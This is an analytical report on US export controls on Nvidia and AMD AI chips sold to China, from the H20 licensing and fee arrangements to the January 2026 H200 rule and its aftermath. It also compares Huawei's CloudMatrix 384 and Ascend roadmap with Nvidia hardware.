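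The new limits restricted training much more severely than the old ones. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, the arithmetic for one step takes at least 1.7 seconds on H100s. On H20s it takes 11.4 seconds, because the chip performs only 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Sending data within each server takes 0.67 seconds on either chip. A developer would need roughly five to seven times as many H20s as H100s to train at the same speed, whereas the H800's slower links required at most about a third more chips.

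Inference is different because it has two stages. The chip first processes the user's prompt, and can work on all its tokens at once. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. If several users are waiting, it can read the parameters once and use them to generate a token for each user. The table gives the minimum times for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter on a single chip, leaving out the memory that the conversations take up.

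| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 0.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Writing the next token for one user | 21 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Writing the next token for each of 100 users | 21 ms | 47 ms |

The Institute for Progress claims that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The table supports this when the chip writes for one user, where the difference is the ratio of the two memory bandwidths. The H20 is far slower at reading prompts, and it is no longer faster when it serves many users with short conversations. With long conversations it can be faster again, because the chip has to fetch stored data about each conversation as well as the parameters. The institute's source is a SemiAnalysis article of 9 November 2023, published before the H20 went on sale, so the figure is better understood as a prediction from specifications than as a measurement.

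IFP argues that inference was a minor part of developing advanced models when BIS wrote its limits, but no longer is. Developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Newer models also reason at length before answering. IFP cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference had grown from 10 percent to 40 percent of the use of Nvidia's chips by February 2024, before reasoning models became common.

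A fixed limit on processing also becomes less effective at constraining memory over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rules left a 23.6-fold gap in processing performance between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which matches the ratio between Nvidia's B300 of 2025 and the H20. The B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth. They find that memory bandwidth doubles about every 3.3 years, less than half as often as 16-bit processing speed. A buyer who must keep using the H20 therefore falls behind much more slowly in work that depends on memory than in work that depends on processing.

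### The memory control of December 2024

In December 2024, BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies such as Huawei need as a component for their own accelerators. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which are placed beside the processor in advanced accelerators. The rule added HBM to 3A090 if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter of the memory's area.

The rule covers HBM sold separately but exempts HBM already packaged with a processor, so Chinese companies could not buy the memory stacks alone but could buy an H20 with the stacks attached. The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to slow Chinese chip production, since IFP accepts that a buyer can't remove the memory and put it on another chip. It makes less sense if the aim is to limit the memory bandwidth available for running AI models.

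The control also came late. Word of the plan leaked nearly six months in advance, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM. IFP proposed two ways to cover the H20. BIS could restrict any data center chip that contains controlled HBM, which would reuse existing definitions, or add memory bandwidth to 3A090 as a third parameter, which would be easier to adjust as chips improve.

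### The license requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China, for the other D:5 countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in any of them. BIS can impose such a requirement on an individual company by letter, which is quicker than publishing a rule first. The same day, NPR reported that the administration had abandoned its plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida residence. Officials later told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a company filing cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025).

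In that filing, Nvidia (2025) described the requirement as covering the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Link speed thus became a criterion again 18 months after BIS removed it. The 2025 wording seems to cover any chip with fast enough links or memory, even if its processing performance is modest, whereas the 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions.

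The new criterion again uses an existing chip as the threshold, so a chip whose memory and links are slightly slower than the H20's might escape it, unless "combination" refers to some total of the two speeds. Nvidia's description leaves this unclear. The company said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP had argued shortly beforehand that large H20 installations probably breached a separate US rule on supercomputers. Fortune (2025) reported that the restrictions also covered AMD's MI308, a rival chip, and its equivalents.

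Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. It also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales from before the requirement, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

### The reversal and the 15 percent payment

The requirement blocked sales for about three months. In July 2025 the administration signaled that it would allow H20 sales, which Fortune (2025) described as part of a trade truce with China. In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and MI308 in China. In late August Nvidia reported that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

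Critics questioned whether the payment was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing license applications. The payment also fits poorly with the security reason for the April requirement. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce the risk that an H20 will end up in a Chinese supercomputer, though it might compensate the government for accepting that risk.

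### The case for and against selling the H20

The argument over the H20 is mostly about whether sales would add to China's computing capacity or displace Chinese chips. In April 2025, after reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, IFP estimated the orders at 1.3 million chips, more than China's existing stock of H20s and over six times the number of chips in xAI's Colossus cluster.

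The comparison with Colossus is misleading for training. The 1.3 million H20s would have about the same processing performance as 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus as IFP counts it, but about the same memory bandwidth as 1.6 million H100s. The order would have added substantially to China's training capacity and enormously to its capacity for inference that depends on memory.

IFP doubted that Chinese suppliers could fill the gap. It cited reports that Huawei's 910C accelerator would have about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and estimated that Huawei had components for only about a million 910Cs. Many of the processor dies came from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US rules. Under US regulations, foreign availability can undermine a control only if the foreign product is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity. IFP thought the 910C did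 not meet the quantity requirement.

IFP also argued that H20s displace chips for American buyers, since Nvidia could sell everything its suppliers could make. This argument is persuasive for future production but weaker for the chips Nvidia had already built for China, because blocking their export would not produce more H100s.

Nvidia and the administration gave more weight to long-term effects. Huang called the export controls a failure and argued that they had caused Nvidia to lose much of its Chinese market and had encouraged local competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, warned that a ban would give Huawei a large protected market and that Huawei could use the profits to expand abroad.

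Lutnick's ranking is about right for memory bandwidth but much too high for processing, where even the older A100 is twice as fast. The argument about dependence is more plausible, since developers who write software for Nvidia's chips cannot easily switch. But it holds only if Huawei loses sales when Nvidia gains them. If Huawei can already sell every accelerator it can make, H20 sales would have little effect on its revenue in the short run, although they might discourage investment in new factories.

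Both sides had expected large H20 sales to China, but in the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October, a tiny fraction of the orders that had alarmed IFP. This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent, because Beijing showed that it could stop the purchases itself. Chinese developers' earlier orders suggest that many of them wanted the H20, so the low sales don't show that the chip was useless to them.

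## The January 2026 rule on selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20, which Beijing was then discouraging its companies from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule did not change the thresholds in ECCN 3A090, so both chips still need a license for China, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Few chips reached China in the first six months, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

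### Which chips and which sales qualify

Chips are eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators is a form of it. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS seems to have chosen the limits to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

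The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips come from a third country, change hands inside China, or are meant for a Chinese company's site abroad. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China.

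### The conditions

According to the rule's summary, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Applicants must also report how many units they have shipped to US customers, which determines the volume cap. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what US customers have bought for use in the United States since the product's launch. The cap is in units in the preamble and in aggregate TPP in the regulatory text, but the two are equivalent if all units have the same TPP.

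The cap excludes chips that Nvidia designs only for China, such as the A800, H800 and H20, because it limits sales to China to half of American sales, and these chips have no American sales. It also limits how many H200s Nvidia can sell to China. IFP estimates that buyers worldwide had installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s by the end of 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s in American data centers, Nvidia could have sold only 1.78 million H200s to China.

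The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, or take factory capacity from chips for American users. This is hard to prove when chips are scarce. The law firm Pillsbury cites a letter in which Representative John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warns that a global DRAM shortage might make the condition difficult to meet. IFP had already pointed out that Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity.

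Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips to check that they are no faster than stated in the application. The laboratory must pick the sample itself, have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

Applicants must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power consumption, and explain any change since launch. The rule defines interconnect bandwidth much as the October 2022 rule did, but leaves out connections to other chips in the same package. The H200's interconnect bandwidth is about 1,030 GB/s, counting NVLink and PCIe, well above the old limit of 600 GB/s. BIS collects this figure but no longer limits it, though it now limits memory bandwidth.

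The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips. The buyer must prevent military users and certain other prohibited parties from using them, including remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must not give the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes many of its models for download. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model it had trained on H200s.

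BIS intends to confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not provide for inspections in China. American officials can verify the chips fairly easily before export, but they learn what happens afterward mostly from information the exporter gets from the buyer.

### The 25 percent tariff

The rule itself contains no fee. The government collects its share through an import tariff that President Trump announced on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. According to Pillsbury, the tariff applies to processor chips, and products containing them, that fall within either row of this table.

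| TPP | Total memory bandwidth | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | MI325X |

Chips for American data centers are exempt from the tariff, as are those for research, repairs, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips bound for China, which must pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review. Collecting it on import also avoids the constitutional objection to the 15 percent payment on H20 sales.

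The H100 qualifies for case-by-case review but appears to escape the tariff, because its memory is too slow for the first row of the table. Importers cannot reclaim the tariff when they re-export the chips, but Pillsbury notes that they may be able to avoid it with a temporary import bond, which lets goods in duty-free for testing if they leave within a set time. The export rule already requires testing in the United States.

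### How the H200 compares with other chips

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | yes |
| B30A | about 28,000 | 4,000 GB/s | no |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 GB/s | no |

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Nvidia proposed selling China the B30A, a version with about half the B300's performance, but President Trump refused to allow it. The B30A exceeds the TPP limit only because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, its TPP would be about 18,000. Its memory is slower than the H200's.

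The H200's extra memory helps it serve many users at once. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves 10 GB on an H100 for data about users' conversations but 71 GB on an H200. Nvidia claims up to twice the H100's inference performance for language models. The H200 also lacks the H20's main weakness, slow computation. In the earlier inference example, the H200 reads a long prompt in 0.6 seconds, compared with 3.9 for the H20, and writes the next token for each of 100 users in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 47 for the H20.

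A buyer can make up for the H200's lower speed by ordering more chips, so comparing single chips overstates how far it is behind Blackwell. IFP therefore compares whole clusters by cost, using rental prices as a guide to hardware prices. At 8 bits, an H200 cluster delivers about 70 percent as much processing per dollar as a B300 cluster, so a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster for roughly 50 percent more. At 4 bits, which the H200 does not support, the figure falls to 20 percent, and the Chinese lab would have to spend about five times as much. At the end of 2025, IFP's industry contacts knew of no company that was benefiting from Blackwell's 4-bit speed in training. If American developers have learned to do so since, the H200 is considerably less competitive than IFP estimated.

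Networking also affects how the H200 compares with Blackwell chips. Nvidia advertised the GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to 4-bit arithmetic, 2.5 to the Blackwell chip's higher price and 3.5 to networking, which leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The networking factor arises because Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell chips in one scale-up network but only eight H200s, and a large mixture-of-experts model may need more than eight chips that can exchange data quickly.

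IFP thinks Chinese companies might remove this handicap by connecting H200s through Nvidia's NVLink switches, which are not under export control. Nvidia once marketed such a network for 256 Hopper chips, but seems to have stopped selling it and may have disabled the feature in firmware. If companies cannot restore the feature, IFP's contacts expect H200s to cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwell chips for the same inference work on typical large mixture-of-experts models. The interconnect figure in a license application does not help determine whether companies can build these larger networks, because a chip has the same bandwidth whether its network contains eight chips or 256.

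### Selling a generation after its successor arrives

The limits of 2022 and 2023 were meant to hold Chinese buyers at one level of performance while American chips improved. The January 2026 rule instead lets officials allow sales of a generation of chips to China after American buyers have moved on to a better one. If officials did this with each generation, China would stay a few years behind, but the performance gap would stop widening. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 President Trump suggested doing the same with Blackwell chips, allowing sales to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

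Older chips can still train leading models, however. By IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. Developers had trained frontier models on earlier generations for about four years on average. At that rate, the H200, released in March 2024, would be used for frontier training until early 2028. That use could end sooner, because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year and the H200 is already two generations behind the latest, Rubin.

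In a study of Nvidia's progress, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that approving the H200 reduced the gap in TPP between the best American chip and the best Nvidia chip available to China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They find the same 3.54-fold gap under the October 2022 rule, because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP. To give an idea of how quickly the rule's limits will age, the table projects the new gap forward, assuming that the H200 remains the best chip for sale to China and that processing speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years.

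| B300 or its successors compared with the H200 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3.5 times | 9 times | 25 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |

On these assumptions, the processing gap will return to its old size in about four years. To keep the gap at 3.5, BIS would have to double the TPP limit every 17 months, and the rule has no schedule for raising it. The estimate is rough, partly because the B300's lead in TPP includes its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. As with the H20, buyers will fall behind more slowly in inference than in training.

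The volume cap also becomes outdated. It depends on total American purchases of the same product, which stop growing once American customers buy only newer chips. If BIS never approved another product, Chinese buyers would eventually use up the quota and could get no more.

### How far sales would narrow the US lead

Before the rule came out, two analyses estimated the effect of H200 sales. IFP compared the AI computing power that each country would obtain from chips produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 exports, it would get about 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely American companies used 4-bit arithmetic. The lower figures also assume that Nvidia's suppliers would shift capacity from Blackwell chips to H200s.

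In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered sales of three million H200s to China in 2026. China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data center almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus. McGuire also expected Chinese cloud companies to build data centers around the world. The rule blocks them from using H200s there, but with enough H200s at home, they could send Chinese chips abroad.

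Both scenarios are much too high under the cap. Exporting three million chips would require six million H200 sales in the United States, well above IFP's figure for all the H100s, H200s and H800s in the world. But smaller exports would still matter. By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China. Under McGuire's central forecast of one million Huawei accelerators in 2026, the approved chips would have at least as much processing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

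The administration defended the sales as good for American industry. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The other arguments for the sales, familiar from the H20 debate, were that keeping Nvidia out would help its Chinese competitors and that selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues give this side some support. They argue that controls strongly encourage a country to develop alternatives, and they doubt that the resulting performance gap lasts. Their main example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe.

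IFP replies that Beijing will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows to be sold, by ordering companies to buy domestic products and restricting foreign ones in critical infrastructure. China would then benefit from American chips while still planning to replace them. Beijing's conduct in 2026 largely fits this prediction. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that officials had offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

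Under this arrangement, developers use American chips for training, the task for which Chinese chips are least suitable, and Chinese manufacturers keep the growing market for inference. This is close to the opposite of what the administration hoped to achieve, although developers who train on H200s would keep using Nvidia's software for that work.

IFP and McGuire were also partly wrong about Beijing, which was still holding back large-scale imports of the H200 almost a year after Washington offered it. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large volumes because China had no rival chip and had imposed no restrictions. McGuire had thought China's refusal of the H20, a much weaker chip, was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better ones.

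### Approvals, deliveries and Nvidia's withdrawal

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission from Washington to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

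Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China for the quarter to 25 October. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, this was about 2.2 percent of its data center revenue, up from less than 1 percent the quarter before. CNA's sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

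The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales to China over the two quarters came to less than $3.5 billion. That is under $6,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, while IFP puts the price of the much weaker H20 at $11,500. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or they had arrived through other companies, or the sources' estimate was too high.

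Chinese demand was strong. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese companies also turned to weaker products that the rules still allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

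On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after reports of an affair with a woman whom US authorities were investigating for possibly smuggling chips and helping Chinese intelligence. The government had also just announced its new rule on remote access.

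Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had applied to send 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. It approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent had requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested by Alibaba. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show how many chips arrived.

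McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The criticism applies most strongly to Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and accounts for more than half of those chips. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew them, and restored them only in June, after BIS had approved their licenses.

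The policy remains in place. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip American companies could sell to China, according to *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* (International Business Times Australia). Asked about Nvidia's decision to stop selling it there, he said he did not expect the policy to change.

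## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as a substitute for restricted accelerators

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips can buy accelerators from Huawei. Its main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a rated processing performance about 80 percent of the Nvidia H100's and less than a third of the Blackwell B200's. Huawei makes up for this by joining 384 of these chips into one machine, the CloudMatrix 384, which has more total processing power than Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The design seems to work well, at least for inference, but Huawei cannot get enough processor dies and memory to meet demand. Controls on the network parts would probably not hinder Huawei much, because China has its own suppliers.

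In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would use the manufacturing processes available to it and compete by building larger systems, which it calls SuperPoDs. Huawei sells the 384-chip hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and rents it out as CloudMatrix.

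### How the machine works

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each server contains eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The 48 servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold a second tier of 112 switch chips. The machine has 448 switch chips in total, more than it has accelerators. Data sent from a 910C to another server goes through a switch on the sender's board, over optical fiber to the second tier, and down to the other server's board. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

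Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists the 910C's links at 784 GB/s in both directions combined, somewhat slower than the H100's 900 GB/s. But an H100 reaches only the seven other chips in its server at that speed, and everything else at 50 GB/s in each direction. A 910C can send data at about 390 GB/s to any of 383 others. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers because the network between its H800 servers was so slow, and a CloudMatrix largely removes that reason for the limit. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek's R1 model over 160 accelerators, with one expert on each of the accelerators' 320 processor dies.

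Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a machine of 16 racks needs optical links. An optical module at each end of a fiber converts electrical signals to light and back. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the machine has 6,912 modules of 400 Gb/s each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* draws on the same analysis but gives their speed as 800 Gb/s. The lower figure fits the rest of the estimate better. SemiAnalysis puts each 910C's links at 2,800 Gb/s in one direction, which would fill seven 400 Gb/s modules at the server end and seven at the switch end. That leaves four of the 18 modules per accelerator for the scale-out network.

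With so many modules, failures are routine. If 1 percent of them failed each year, the machine would lose more than one a week. Nvidia never put its similar network for 256 Hopper chips into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. Xu claimed, without giving failure rates, that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable for the next generation of machines, partly by detecting a fault and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds.

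### Comparison with Nvidia's 72-chip rack

The table compares the CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, using SemiAnalysis's estimates as Tom's Hardware reports them. Speeds are for dense 16-bit operations.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times |
| Speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.3 times |
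| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 128 GB | 0.7 times |
| Link speed per chip, one direction | 900 GB/s | 350 GB/s | 0.4 times |
| Total speed (trillion operations per second) | 180,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 times |
| Total memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 times |
| Power per trillion operations per second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 times |

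Huawei gives the same total speed, 300,000 trillion operations per second. The power figure is an outside estimate. Patel and colleagues originally estimated that the machine used 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack.

The per-chip figures support the claim that Huawei is well behind in chip technology. The system totals are consistent with this, because the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system and fills 16 racks instead of one. If Nvidia joined 384 B200s in the same way, they would be about three times as fast as Huawei's machine.

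The totals are better evidence of how large a model one machine can run without sending data over a slow network. Patel and colleagues consider Huawei's scale-up network arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling, even though its chips are a generation behind. That seems fair if the networks are judged by the number of chips they connect, but each Nvidia chip has links more than twice as fast as Huawei's.

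Power per operation affects running costs and how many machines a site can power. Nvidia's racks would need about 242 kW to match one CloudMatrix, roughly 317 kW less than Huawei's system uses. At $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some Chinese regions, the extra electricity costs about $155,000 a year excluding cooling, or roughly the price of 14 H20s. Patel and colleagues argue that power is not a limiting factor in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has.

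The CloudMatrix is also closer to the H100 than to Blackwell in power use. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kW per chip including its share of servers, storage and switches. The CloudMatrix uses almost the same power per chip, but because the 910C is slower than the H100, it needs about 23 percent more power for the same number of operations per second.

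These comparisons leave out how many scarce components each machine uses. One CloudMatrix contains 768 processor dies, two in each of its 384 chips, and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B200 also has two dies, but it delivers more than three times as much processing power as one of those chips. Needing more dies is a worse handicap than a higher power bill for a company that can buy electricity easily but has difficulty buying dies.

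### Performance against the H100

On paper, 384 Ascend 910Cs have the processing performance of about 300 H100s. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, which would reduce the total to about 230. He uses the 60 percent figure in a passage about training, but IFP had reported it as a measure of inference performance.

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of a CloudMatrix's accelerators and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips. The table gives tokens per second per chip. "Ideal balance" assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the model's experts.

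| Task | 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, default settings | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 (DeepSeek's live service) |
| Reading prompts, ideal balance | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 (DeepSeek's test) |
| Generating text | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 (live service), 2,325 (test) |

The 910C achieves about 90 percent of the H100's throughput in all three rows, more than expected from its processing speed. The fast network and software tuned to one model probably both help. The higher figure is therefore consistent with the estimate of 60 percent, which may describe what a customer gets with less preparation.

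Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow produced the 910C figures themselves, and the test conditions differed slightly. For text generation, each H100 handled 128 requests at once and each 910C handled 96. The throughput figures for both chips assume that the model correctly predicts an extra token 70 percent of the time, which raises throughput.

Zuo and colleagues emphasize another measure, throughput divided by processing speed, on which the 910C beats the H100 by 17 percent when generating text. This is evidence that Huawei uses its chips efficiently, but not that the 910C is the better chip. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has about 25 percent more bandwidth than the H100 relative to its 8-bit processing speed. That difference alone could explain the advantage.

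There is less evidence about training. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, a step would take at least 2.9 seconds on 910Cs, compared with 2.4 on H100s, if the chips did not compute and communicate at the same time. This assumes both chips get equally close to their peak speeds, which favors Huawei if the 60 percent figure also holds for training.

Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for large systems. In a company simulation, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators used 2.75 times as much of its processing power when built from systems of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers. Huawei also states that communication takes up over 40 percent of training time in conventional clusters, but at 40 percent, removing all communication would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For faster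 links alone to produce a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take up at least 64 percent of training time, so the simulation must have assumed an unusually slow conventional cluster or included other improvements.

### The Ascend 950 and the larger machines

Huawei updated its chip roadmap in September 2026. The table gives the specifications that Tom's Hardware reported, plus each chip's TPP, calculated from its fastest listed format. The figures for the 980 are preliminary.

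| Chip | Planned release | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Links, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
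| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 38.4 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |

The PR versions are for recommendation systems and for reading prompts, and the DT versions are for training and generating text. The 950's TPP is about a third lower than the 910C's. McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to produce advanced chips in China, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. The comparison might be less unfavorable if the 950 has only one processor die, as Xu's references to "the Ascend 950 Die" could imply. The 910C has two, so each die would then be about 28 percent faster, and Huawei could build more chips from the same number of dies. Huawei has also focused much more on the 950's links than on its arithmetic, which fits its strategy of building larger systems.

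McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing more powerful than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved its 960DT training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) would match the H200's, and its memory bandwidth would be twice as high. However, Nvidia had already reached that TPP with the H100 in 2022. Huawei's 970 would match the TPP of Nvidia's B300 three years after the B300 came out.

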